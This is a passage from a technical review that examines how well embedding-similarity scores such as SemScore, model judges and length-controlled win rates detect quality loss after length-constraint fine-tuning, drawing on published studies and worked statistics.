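Both of Aynetdinov and Akbik's main figures are model-level, and they publish no answer-level correlation over the whole test set. The closest they come is a breakdown of four models over 15 groups of tasks. SemScore's correlation (tau) with the human grades was perfect in six groups and 0.333 in the group for Overleaf, an editor for scientific documents. Four models form only six pairs, so reversing one pair lowers tau by 0.333. Some of their sample answers also have scores that don't match their grades. A short piece of code graded A scored 0.49, while a list of film genres graded B scored 0.913.

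Averaging reduces such errors if they are random. Suppose SemScore's error on a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 252 independent answers, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 0.2/√252, or about 0.013, which is small enough to tell most of the twelve models apart. But averaging doesn't remove bias. If SemScore rates every answer from one model 0.05 too high because of its style, the model's average is also 0.05 too high, however many prompts the tester adds.

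The gap between the two correlations can be large. According to *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019), BLEU's correlation with human grades of translations into English was above 0.9 for whole systems but below 0.5 for single segments. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites a study of conversational systems in which agreement with people on single labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on the measure, even when the ranking of the systems matched the human ranking perfectly.

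Model judges show the same pattern. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges with human votes on 4,000 pairs of answers from nine models. The judges' median agreement with the human votes was only 0.217 (kappa) on single verdicts. On the ranking of the models, it was 0.667 (tau), with individual judges ranging from 0.167 to 0.889. Nine models form only 36 pairs, so a judge with a tau of 0.889 orders just four more pairs the way the human votes do than a judge with a tau of 0.667.

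The most informative answer-level test of embedding similarity on general instructions is in *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Four people judged each of 1,752 pairs of model answers to 438 instructions. The similarity method chose the answer closer to a human-written reference, using RoBERTa-large instead of SemScore's encoder. The table shows how often each method agreed with the majority of the human judges.

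| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.2% |
| ROUGE | 60.3% |
| Embedding similarity | 62.5% |
| Model judge (Llama 3.1 70B) | 66.2% |
| Another human judge | 67.0% |

Similarity's 62.5% should be compared with the 67% rate at which people agreed with one another. It is about three quarters of the way from random choice to a human judge, and the Llama judge is nearly level with a human. Similarity did best where an answer is either right or wrong. It reached 71.5% on checking facts, slightly above the human judges, but only 48.4% on brainstorming, barely better than chance. A request for ideas has many good answers, and a reference can contain only a few.

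Model-level correlation matters most to a developer who wants to know whether a model's answers got worse on average. Answer-level accuracy matters when the developer uses SemScore to find the prompts on which tuning made answers worse, or to discard weak answers from a training set. A score that is less accurate on individual answers also takes more prompts to reveal a small change.

### Encoders, references and test sets

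Aynetdinov and Akbik acknowledge that SemScore depends on the encoder, that it needs at least one good reference answer, and that they tested it on a small set of instructions. Later work is relevant to all three limitations.

*SemScore* asks anyone who reports a SemScore to use all-mpnet-base-v2 or name the encoder, because its own results changed with the encoder. With DeBERTa, the model it used for BERTScore, averaging the embeddings of all the tokens gave a tau of 0.870, while taking the embedding of one special token gave 0.756. In *SEFORA* (2026), which concerns feedback on student essays, people rated how similar two comments were. Embedding similarity from MPNet, the model family that SemScore's encoder belongs to, correlated with these ratings at below 0.3. A larger encoder from OpenAI reached 0.67, but only after the researchers put a phrase describing the task in front of each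 comment. The low figure for MPNet is a little worrying because people were rating similarity itself, not quality.

The range of scores also depends on the encoder. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) reports average cosine similarities above 99% for every model it tested with RoBERTa-large. Even so, 59.2% of Mistral-7B's answers scored above 99.5%, compared with 11.0% of Gemma2-9B's. On such a scale, a fall of half a point could be large, and a tester who dismissed it might miss a real loss.

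Lyu and colleagues found that human-written references don't always raise agreement with human judges. Their model judges did better with human-written references, but embedding similarity did better with references from GPT-4-Turbo. They suspect that models write in similar styles, which makes one model's answer easier to match with another's.

A poor reference can make the comparison much less reliable. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU to choose between pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and checked the choices against users' votes. With one reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BLEU agreed with the users more than 72% of the time, and with five references it reached 74.2%. With one reference from a tiny Qwen model, agreement was 60.9%, below the 65.1% from always picking the longer answer. BERTScore performed about as well as BLEU when both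 used a Claude reference. Using several strong references therefore seems a simple way to improve any measure of this kind, although Chang and colleagues tested the effect of adding references only for BLEU.

BLEU also agreed less with users when the references differed more in length from the answers (a correlation of −0.78 across the models that wrote the references). Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, and agreement was only 69.5%. SemScore doesn't count matching words, so length differences may affect it less, but a carmaker who scores eight-second replies against full-length reference answers would need to check this.

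The third limit, the small test set, makes the correlations uncertain. Aynetdinov and Akbik give no confidence intervals for theirs. Deutsch and colleagues report a 95% interval for tau of −0.09 to 0.84 for ROUGE-2, a measure of shared word pairs, from a test with 16 summarisers and 100 graded summaries each. The SemScore test had more graded answers per model but fewer models, and SemScore's advantage over BERTScore was 0.03.

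## What similarity scores miss

SemScore can reveal a loss of quality only if worse answers get lower scores. It should also stay the same when only an answer's wording, tone or length changes. Researchers have tested both conditions with pairs of texts in which they knew exactly what differed, and the scores often failed. The validation on twelve models did little to reveal these failures, because most of those models differed by much more than a reversed instruction or a wrong number.

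### Negation

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested SemScore's encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, on pairs of sentences that people had rated as nearly equivalent. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, turning "The horse is white", for example, into "The horse is not white". The encoder should place the first sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. It did so in 71.45% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. A harder test offered three candidates that mixed negation with opposites, only one of which kept the original meaning. The encoder picked it 31.32% of the time, slightly below the 33.33% expected from guessing.

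The same encoder's scores correlated at 0.86 with human ratings of sentence similarity, so a developer who saw only that figure would not expect a problem. Cao points out that such ratings mostly reflect topic, and a sentence has the same topic as its negation. Some newer encoders did much better on the harder test, and the best scored 81.78%. But a developer who switches encoders can no longer compare results with published SemScores.

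Long texts probably make the problem worse. All-mpnet-base-v2 averages the embeddings of all the tokens in a text, so changing one word tends to affect the similarity score less in a long answer. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with another encoder, SONAR, and a long sentence about research grants. Adding the harmless words "very well" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

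Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined a program that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their similarity falls below 0.60. One instruction began "Withhold the study drug" and its rewrite began "Administer the study drug", yet the two scored 0.9608. The program raised no alarm for any of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, all of which scored at least 0.832. Frias also tested the answer checker in LlamaIndex, a software toolkit, which accepts an answer if its similarity to the reference is at least 0.8. It accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the encoder.

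Frias then compared two kinds of edit on twenty instructions, using nine encoder set-ups. One edit reversed the instruction, and the other restated it faithfully in new words. The restatement moved the embedding further in all 180 comparisons, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. However, the reversals kept most of the original words, while the restatements kept very few. When Frias compared edits that kept similar shares of the words, the reversal moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons. The embeddings did reflect the reversal, but a complete change of wording had a much larger effect.

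These tests were small, with ten pairs for each type of edit, all labelled by one person. They still matter for constraint training because it often rewords almost every answer. A tuned model that rephrases its answers correctly could have a larger drop in SemScore than one that keeps the old phrasing but reverses the instruction to the driver.

An obvious repair is to add a natural language inference model, which predicts whether one text supports or contradicts another. *Semantic-Eval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a similarity score by such a model's confidence. In its example, two texts give opposite answers about whether a post showed signs of psychological risk. Their similarity was 0.40 and the confidence was 0.648, so the final score was 0.259. Frias tried an inference model on its own, with less encouraging results. It ranked a faithful rewrite above an altered one 83%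 of the time on the first set of instructions but only 53% of the time, close to chance, on a separately written set.

### Numbers, names and specialist knowledge

Changed quantities were among the worst cases in Frias's test of the alarm program. A faithful rewrite scored higher than an instruction with an altered quantity or unit in only 16% of comparisons on one set and 7% on the other. In the rest, the altered instruction scored at least as high for similarity to the original.

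Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 encoders on short phrases such as "5 meters". They checked whether two nearby quantities had more similar embeddings than two distant ones. All-mpnet-base-v2 ordered 71.8% of the pairs correctly, the third-best result. The best encoder scored 75.4%, and chance would be 50%. In one of its errors, all-mpnet-base-v2 placed 2.5 metres closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres. Opitz and Michail found that similarity often followed the characters in the phrase, and 2.5 and 7.5 differ by only one digit.

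Full sentences don't seem to help much. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. In one example, the question is who owns over 15% of a company, and the two answers give an investor a stake of 20% or 5%. The right answer's embedding should be closer to the question's embedding, but across 13 encoders and several ways of writing numbers, it was closer 54% of the time. MPNet scored 51.5% on the original set, close to the 50% expected by chance.

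SemScore's task is easier than this, because the reference answer normally contains the right number and the encoder doesn't need to compute whether 20 is more than 15. Even so, an answer that gives a tyre pressure of 3.2 bar instead of 2.3 might score almost as high as the correct one, as with the wrong swallow speeds.

Names cause the opposite error when two texts use different names for the same thing. An encoder can link a headline about "America's Team" to the Dallas Cowboys only if it has learned the nickname. In *Text Encoders Lack Knowledge*, Gatto, Sharif and colleagues (2023) built 100 pairs of texts in each of three fields so that judging their similarity would require this kind of knowledge. They compared the similarity scores with human ratings.

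| Field | Best encoder | ChatGPT, asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Political news | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Health | 0.51 | 0.78 |

The figures are rank correlations. On a standard set of sentence pairs, the best encoder reached 0.88, so specialist knowledge made a large difference. Gatto and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs, so ordinary answers would usually cause fewer errors. But writing about cars has plenty of jargon too. "Limp mode" and "reduced engine power" can describe the same fault, but an encoder with little training on car manuals may score them as only loosely related.

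### Length and the cut at 384 word pieces

Text length can also change similarity scores. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words, cut them all to the same length, and computed the average similarity between different comments. They repeated this at lengths from 10 to 150 words. With a DeBERTa encoder, the average rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, and with BGE it rose from 0.452 to 0.612. With all-mpnet-base-v2, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, with no steady trend.

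This supports using SemScore, at least with the recommended encoder. With the other two encoders, a pair of long texts scores as more similar than a pair of short ones, even if their subjects have nothing in common. An earlier study by Liu had reported that conservatives' comments became more uniform after 2022 while liberals' hardly changed. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, and the random comments reproduced 81% of the difference between the groups.

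A developer could run this check by replacing each answer from the base policy and the tuned model with an equally long answer to some other prompt, then computing the scores again. If the gap between the two models' scores stays about the same, length is probably the cause.

There is some dispute about whether length itself causes the effect. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes much of it to changes of subject within a text. Embeddings crowded together much more when the researchers joined unrelated sentences than when they lengthened a text by repeating its sentences. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) argues that length alone is unlikely to shift similarity much, because no single number in the embedding correlated strongly with it. However, the correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.2 across 4,410 examples, compared with the roughly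 0.015 expected if the examples were independent and length had no effect. Many weak correlations could also add up in the cosine similarity.

Liu and Shu compared comments of equal length, but a model trained for brevity may write thirty words where the reference has two hundred. Its similarity score may then fall because the short answer leaves things out, and part of that drop would reflect a real loss of quality.

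A simpler problem is that similarity scores can leave out the end of a very long answer. According to the model card for all-mpnet-base-v2, reproduced in Hugging Face's *all mpnet base v2*, the encoder is meant for sentences and short paragraphs and by default cuts any input after 384 word pieces (words or parts of words), which is roughly 300 English words. Another file gives a limit of 512. When paulmoonraker asked which number applies in *max model size / max seq length*, a discussion on the model's official page, Tom Aarsen, answering for the software's makers, confirmed that 384 takes priority and is the length the encoder was trained for. One user's installation nevertheless showed 512, so the setting is worth checking.

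SemScore's encoder cuts off long texts, and anything after the cut has no effect on the score. If a tuned model writes 500 words, roughly the last 200 could repeat one sentence or contradict the rest without changing the score. The encoder also cuts long reference answers, so a short answer that covers the whole subject would be compared with only the first part of the reference. Testers should report how many answers and references exceed the limit, or score long texts in sections.

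### One reference for many good answers

Suppose the reference answer about the orange engine lamp advises the driver to continue gently and see a garage. Another good answer might suggest first checking that the fuel cap is tight, because a loose one can trigger the lamp. That answer shares little with the reference, so it would probably score below a vague reply about engine faults and garages. With only one reference, SemScore penalises good answers that differ from that reference as well as wrong answers.

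Constraint training can make this penalty larger for the tuned model than for the base policy. If the tuned model has to fit its advice into eight seconds, it may mention only the fuel cap, where the base policy would have listed several possible causes, including those in the reference. The tuned model's similarity score falls even if the driver would have been just as happy with the short answer.

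How much this matters probably depends on how many good answers a prompt has. Li and colleagues compared BERTScore with human grades of news summaries. The correlation was 0.60 on CNN/Daily Mail, where summaries usually run to several sentences, but 0.30 on XSum, where one sentence sums up the whole article. Two good writers could easily choose different points for that sentence. However, the researchers used a Dutch version of XSum, and the change of language may also have lowered the correlation. A GPT-4 judge reached 0.84 on the same summaries, so the human grades were consistent enough to predict.

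A tester can collect several good references for each prompt, as Chang and colleagues did for BLEU, but those references can't cover every good answer to an open-ended request, such as one for gift ideas or a bedtime story.

### When imitation raises the score

Reference answers can also make a tuned model look better than it is. If they share the style of the training answers, a model that learns that style will score higher on similarity whether or not its answers improve.

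In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025) trained models to sound conversational for use in voice assistants. They measured tone with the Flesch reading-ease formula, which gives higher scores to text with shorter words and sentences, and counted an answer as conversational if it scored at least 60. A Gemini model wrote 10,000 questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, then simplified each answer until it scored at least 75. The researchers used up to 9,000 of these pairs for training and kept 1,000 for testing. The same model therefore wrote both the training answers and the reference answers, in the same chatty style.

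The table shows results for GPT-4o mini and one of the more successful Llama configurations. Marquardt and Brule computed similarity as SemScore does, but with a different encoder.

| Model and training | Conversational answers | Similarity to reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, no training | 21.6% | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 100 examples | 95.1% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 9,000 examples | 97.6% | 0.86 |
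| GPT-4o mini, no training | 29.4% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o mini, 9,000 examples | 97.8% | 0.87 |

Marquardt and Brule report that similarity rose under every fine-tuning condition, and they found "no evidence for deteriorating model responses". Their detailed figures include a few runs in which similarity stayed at 0.79 to two decimal places and the tone hardly changed. With one Llama configuration, 100 examples raised the share of conversational answers only from 22.0% to 23.2% and left similarity at 0.79. With 1,000 examples, the share rose to 91.1% and similarity to 0.85.

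The similarity score seems to have reflected tone. A hundred examples are enough to teach a model to start its answers with "Well" or "So", but they can't teach it much about a thousand other Wikipedia subjects. One training question is about why a swimming pool closed and what remains there. A tuned model could invent a year and a reason in the right chatty style, and might well score higher than a formal reply with the correct facts. The training may not have made the answers worse, but a rising similarity score can't establish that.

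Style may also explain the similarity gain of Schenke and Baumann's Model 1. To estimate how much style contributes, a tester could have another model rewrite the answers the original model gave before fine-tuning, using the new style but keeping the content, and then score the rewritten answers. If their similarity rises as much as the tuned model's did, style alone can explain the gain.

### How an average hides wrong answers

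Even without a change of style, a few serious errors can disappear in an average. Suppose that a model has an average similarity of 0.80, and that after tuning one answer in twenty becomes wrong. A reversed instruction or a changed number often lowers similarity only slightly, so let each of these answers fall from 0.80 to 0.76. The change in the average is

0.05 × (0.76 − 0.80) = −0.002

The new average of 0.798 still rounds to 0.80, but a driver who asks the assistant twenty questions will now get, on average, one more wrong answer than before.

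Only a very large test could reliably detect this fall. The margin of about ±0.005 estimated for Schenke and Baumann's test is too wide. Because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of prompts, narrowing it to ±0.002 would take about 9,600 prompts.

Testing more prompts wouldn't solve the problem if the style of the answers changed too. If one answer in twenty becomes wrong and its score falls by 0.04, the average falls by 0.002, and the other nineteen answers need to gain only about 0.0021 each to cancel that loss. Llama's gain in the tone experiment was about 0.06, thirty times the average loss. If the two effects added together, every answer could become wrong and lose 0.04, and the average would still rise by 0.02.

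### A medical model trained to stop early

In *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation*, Abbas, Malik and colleagues (2026) measured both similarity and accuracy after training a model to be brief. They applied their method, PECA, to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to shorten its answers to medical questions, because doctors at the bedside don't have time to read long ones. They trained it on 8,000 medical problems with worked reasoning and answers.

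A penalty on the number of tokens wouldn't work in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. A count moves in whole steps, so a tiny change to the weights usually leaves it unchanged and gives the training nothing to follow. PECA instead acts on the probability that the model ends its answer at a given point, which changes smoothly with the weights. The training minimises

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × stopping loss

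The stopping loss is the average of −log(probability of stopping) over all positions in the training answer after the 64th token. The loss at one of these positions is 4.6 if the model gives stopping a probability of 0.01, and 0.69 if the probability is 0.5. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Beyond the 64th token the two parts of the loss conflict, because the training answer continues while the penalty favours stopping. Suppose they have equal weight per token before λ is applied. Let p be the probability of the next token in the training answer and q the probability of stopping. The loss at that position is −log p − λ log q, and with p + q = 1 it is lowest when

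q = λ / (1 + λ)

This gives stopping probabilities of 0.20, 0.33 and 0.50 for the three strengths that Abbas and colleagues tried.

| Training | Mean length in tokens | BERTScore | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 256.0 | 0.129 | 40.8% |
| PECA, λ = 0.25 | 69.7 | 0.118 | 44.0% |
| PECA, λ = 0.50 | 66.2 | 0.117 | 31.9% |
| PECA, λ = 1.00 | 65.2 | 0.113 | 4.6% |

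The average lengths fit this calculation quite well. During testing, the model always chose the most probable token. With λ = 1, a model that had fitted the objective perfectly would stop as soon as it passed the 64th token, unless the next token was certain. With a weaker penalty, it would continue for a few more tokens until the next one was uncertain. Averages just above 64 suggest that the model had learned something close to a fixed ceiling, although Abbas and colleagues write that it learned when to stop and did not simply run into one.

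BERTScore barely changed across the three penalties, which Abbas and colleagues take as a sign that PECA removed only padding. But between λ = 0.25 and λ = 1.00, accuracy fell by 39.4 percentage points while BERTScore fell by 0.005. The largest drop in BERTScore, from 0.129 to 0.118, came with the only rise in accuracy. A developer who chose between these models by BERTScore would have picked ordinary fine-tuning and seen little reason to avoid the strongest penalty.

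An accuracy of 4.6% is far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Knowing less medicine can't alone explain this, so most responses probably contained no usable choice. Abbas and colleagues write that at λ = 1.00 most responses were one or two tokens long. That seems inconsistent with an average length of 65.2 tokens, unless they mean the multiple-choice test, for which they give no lengths.

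The main weakness in the comparison is that BERTScore and length were measured on 1,000 medical problems held out from the training collection, while accuracy was measured on 1,000 questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The answers to the held-out problems may have stayed fairly good while the model failed on the exam format. If so, the collapse occurred only on prompts that BERTScore didn't cover, which is still a serious problem for a developer who relies on one similarity test. BERTScore is also a different measure from SemScore, which might have given different results.

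The gain from the lightest penalty is also doubtful. Answers after ordinary fine-tuning averaged exactly 256.0 tokens, which suggests that every answer reached a 256-token limit. Abbas and colleagues give a limit of 128 tokens in their set-up but 256 in an example. In that example, the ordinary model reached the limit while still discussing possible causes of a patient's bleeding, while the model trained with λ = 0.25 named the right diagnosis in 68 tokens. If the limit also cut off answers in the multiple-choice test, PECA may have raised accuracy mainly by making answers short enough to finish. This could be useful in a hospital that enforces such a limit, but it wouldn't show that the model's medical reasoning had improved.

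The rise of 3.2 points could also be due to chance. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and Abbas and colleagues trained each version only once. Some of the training problems came from MedMCQA, but all four versions used the same training data, so any overlap should have affected them in similar ways. None of these issues could account for the fall to 4.6%.

### What similarity can still do

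Similarity scores work much better when the change is large. Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025), in *SAGE*, tested five commercial encoders on several tasks. In one task, an encoder should rate a copy with harmless edits as most similar to the original document, then a summary, then a copy with an altered meaning. The encoders produced this order for only 1.1% to 31.9% of documents. But they were good at grouping texts by subject, where the best encoder scored 0.483 and the best word-matching method 0.209. They also predicted people's preferences between summaries better than word matching did.

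An off-topic answer is therefore much easier to detect than a wrong number. In Liu and Shu's data, two random comments had an average similarity of 0.111 with all-mpnet-base-v2. If one answer in twenty dropped from 0.80 to that level, the average would fall by about 0.034, seventeen times the drop in the example with wrong answers. Even a test of a few hundred prompts would probably reveal a drop that large.

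Similarity scores can miss vague answers. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) examined systems that try to recover language from brain recordings. Fixed texts that made no use of the recordings still received a noticeable BERTScore, partly because common phrases resemble almost anything. A tester can measure this effect by scoring one stock reply, such as "That's a great question", against every reference.

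Similarity scores can also detect a change of style, as the tone experiment shows, but they don't show whether the change is an improvement. All-mpnet-base-v2 has about 110 million weights, so it can score thousands of answers in minutes on ordinary hardware. The developer doesn't need reference answers for this. They can give the base policy and the tuned model the same plain prompts and measure how similar the two sets of answers are. To see how much variation is normal, they can also compare two separate answers from the base policy to each prompt. If the tuned model's answers differ from the base policy's by much more than that, the training has changed something, and the developer can start by reading the lowest-scoring pairs.

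## Teaching length limits through preference pairs

A model judge needs no reference answer, so it avoids many of the errors of similarity scores. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used one to grade models they had trained to respect length limits. The study, from Meta and New York University, first appeared in 2024 and its models are old, but it still matters because it graded answers to plain prompts, which most experiments on constraints leave out. The researchers found no loss of quality on those prompts, though their scores do not rule out a moderate one.

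### One preference, three training pairs

LIFT-DPO adds length limits to ordinary preference data and then trains with DPO. For example, if people preferred a 200-word answer about engine lamps to a 120-word one, the method keeps that pair and makes two copies with a length limit in the prompt.

| Prompt | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 200 words | 120 words |
| 210 words or less | 200 words | 120 words |
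| 150 words or less | 120 words | 200 words |

The limit of 210 is the longer answer's length plus ten, so both answers pass. The limit of 150 is a random number between the two lengths, so the better, longer answer breaks it and becomes the rejected one. The same two answers appear in all three rows, so a model has to use the number in the prompt to get every row right. Learning only which answer is better, or only to be brief, isn't enough. If people originally preferred the shorter answer, both copies keep the original order.

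Yuan and colleagues trained on 3,200 original pairs and 5,954 pairs with length limits, so about a third of the prompts had no limit. They also saved the model at intervals and chose a version by its average win rate on prompts with and without limits. Both steps should help preserve the quality of answers to prompts without limits.

The reported count of 1,083 reversed pairs seems to be a mistake. The preferred answer was clearly longer in 1,894 of the original pairs, and each of those should produce one reversed pair. If the correct count is 1,894, about a fifth of all the training pairs taught the model to choose the answer that people had liked less.

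### Obeying the limit and answering well

To test the models, Yuan and colleagues added a length limit to each of 802 AlpacaEval prompts. For each prompt, they took answers from three leading models of early 2024, set the limit to the length of the shortest, and compared the tested model's answer with that one. With the Llama 2 70B base model, the share of answers that exceeded the limit fell from 65.8% after standard DPO to 7.1% after LIFT-DPO, and the win rate rose from 4.6% to 13.6%.

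This win rate combines obedience with quality, because an answer over the limit loses automatically. A simple division separates them:

win rate within the limit = win rate / (1 − violation rate)

This gives 13.5% for standard DPO (4.6 / 0.342) and 14.6% for LIFT-DPO (13.6 / 0.929). The table shows the same calculation for all four models, with standard DPO first in each cell.

| Starting model | Violations | Win rate, all answers | Win rate within the limit |
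|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base | 65.8% → 7.1% | 4.6% → 13.6% | 13.5% → 14.6% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 15.1% → 2.7% | 10.4% → 14.2% | 12.2% → 14.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 58.1% → 6.1% | 5.0% → 11.1% | 11.9% → 11.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.1% → 3.1% | 25.1% → 25.6% | 27.0% → 26.4% |

For the two base models, nearly all of the gain came from staying within the length limit. Answers within the limit were about as good as they were before training. This comparison is rough, because the answers that met the limit before and after training may have been to different prompts, but it gives no sign that the training made short answers worse.

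Preference pairs seem to have been essential. After the supervised stage alone, before DPO, Llama 2 70B Chat broke 50.5% of the limits, up from 28.2% before any of this training. Supervised examples show the model only answers that fit the limit. Schenke and Baumann got most of their accuracy from supervised training, but they had far more examples and used exact targets, which give a model more information about length than upper limits do.

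LIFT-DPO also kept violations below 10% for the Llama 2 base model when the researchers cut the length limits to a tenth of their original size, which put most of them under 50 words. Upper limits are easier to obey than exact targets, since a very short answer always passes. The 2024 version of *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* gives an example in which a user asks for help with handwriting and limits the answer to 20 words. The trained model replied, "Yes, I'd be happy to help you improve your handwriting skills!" This reply meets the limit but contains no advice, so it is about as unhelpful as the car assistant's evasive reply about the engine lamp.

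### Taking length out of the win rate

Yuan and colleagues evaluated answers to plain prompts with AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Such judges favour long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by comparing GPT-4 Turbo's normal answers with those it gave when told to be concise or detailed. The concise answers won 22.9% of comparisons and the detailed ones won 64.3%.

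If training for length also changes how much a model writes on prompts without a length limit, its win rate may change even if the quality of its answers doesn't. Other kinds of training can also change answer length. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), models trained with a verifier reward averaged 434 to 440 tokens on AlpacaEval prompts, compared with 668 before training.

Dubois and colleagues correct for length with a regression that predicts the judge's choice:

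P(win) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

length term = φ × tanh(d / s)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into a probability. The model term represents the model's strength relative to its opponent, and the instruction term adjusts for the prompt's difficulty. In the length term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect for this model. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less. After the regression is fitted, setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities over the 805 prompts gives an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

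Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model and instruction terms add up to −1.0, φ is 0.8, and the answer is one standard deviation shorter than its opponent. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(−1) = −0.61, and the answer's predicted chance of winning is logistic(−1.61), or 17%. Without the length term, that chance would be logistic(−1.0), or 27%.

This correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. But as with SemScore, the models were a mixed group.

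More fundamentally, the correction treats the whole effect of length as bias. If tuning leads the car assistant to answer the parked driver's warranty question in two sentences, the driver may miss something important. The regression could attribute the judge's lower rating to length and remove it from the score. Dubois and colleagues tested an extreme case by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving only strong answers of about the same length as the opponent's intact. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%, because the model now did badly only when its answers were short. Adding a penalty that keeps φ small reduced the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

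The estimate can also fail without any cheating. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. If a model has learned to always write much less than its opponent, any estimate of how it would do at equal length is an extrapolation.

Yuan and colleagues gave one LIFT-DPO model, based on Llama 3 8B Instruct, different length limits on the AlpacaEval prompts, and its length-controlled score ranged from 23% to 29%. Some of that range may reflect differences in quality, since a fuller answer can be more useful. But its weights were the same throughout, so a gap of a few points between two models could come merely from how much each one tends to write.

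Another approach is to compare answers of similar length. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate by 4.73 points in ordinary comparisons, but by only 3.20 points when the answers were matched for length. About a third of the apparent gain therefore came from longer answers.

### Was there a loss on plain prompts?

Yuan and colleagues compare LIFT-DPO models with models trained by standard DPO and write that the LIFT-DPO models show "no performance degradation" when given no length instructions. They also report results for the original chat models, so readers can compare each tuned model with the one it was trained from.

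| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Mean words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, untouched | 22.6% | 22.9% | 303 |
| After standard DPO | 25.8% | 26.3% | 308 |
| After LIFT-DPO | 22.7% | 26.5% | 285 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, untouched | 14.7% | 13.9% | 296 |
| After standard DPO | 12.6% | 23.3% | 218 |
| After LIFT-DPO | 12.9% | 20.5% | 242 |

Compared with standard DPO, the Llama 3 model's score fell 3.1 points on the raw measure and rose 0.2 on the length-controlled one. The Llama 2 Chat model's score rose 0.3 points on the raw measure and fell 2.8 on the length-controlled one. To support its claim, the published paper cites the score that rose for each model: the length-controlled score for Llama 3 and the raw score for Llama 2 Chat. The 2024 version reported the drop in Llama 3's raw score, but neither version discusses the drop in Llama 2 Chat's length-controlled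 score.

Chance could explain either loss. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 25% has a standard error of about

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 805) = 0.015

or 1.5 points. If the two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 2.1 points, and the 95% interval for the Llama 3 result would run from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 1. The true interval is probably somewhat narrower because both models answered the same prompts. On the other hand, the results cover only one trained model per method, and another training run might have come out differently. The data therefore don't establish a loss, but they don't rule out one that users would notice either, and the researchers set no limit in advance on how large a loss would be acceptable.

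LIFT-DPO left Llama 3's raw score the same as the original model's and raised its length-controlled score by 3.6 points. It lowered Llama 2 Chat's raw score by 1.8 points and raised its length-controlled score by 6.6. A developer deciding whether to release the tuned model needs this comparison with the original. But the training also included ordinary preference pairs, which may have improved the answers and hidden some harm from the length pairs. Standard DPO used the same ordinary pairs without the limits, so it is the better baseline for measuring how the limits affect answer quality.

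The study tested both the original chat models and the fine-tuned ones on prompts with and without length limits. After fine-tuning, Llama 3's raw score went from 22.6% to 22.7% on plain prompts and from 22.5% to 25.6% on prompts with limits. We can't calculate from these figures how much stating a limit lowers the score, because the two tests compared the models against different opposing answers.

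MT-Bench, a set of 80 harder questions that a model judge scores out of ten, gives a weak hint of harm. Overall scores changed little between standard DPO and LIFT-DPO, by between −0.13 and +0.09. But scores for mathematics, coding and reasoning fell for all four models:

| Starting model | Standard DPO | LIFT-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base | 5.30 | 4.77 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 5.03 | 4.70 |
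| Llama 3 8B, base | 4.90 | 4.40 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 6.30 | 6.27 |

The paper prints the third row's figures under the heading for writing and the humanities, but the overall averages are correct only if the two columns are swapped. These three subjects have 30 questions in total, so the drops could still be noise. Yuan and colleagues also tried length limits on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, but reported only how often the models broke the limits, not how many problems they solved.

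### Shorter answers through reinforcement learning

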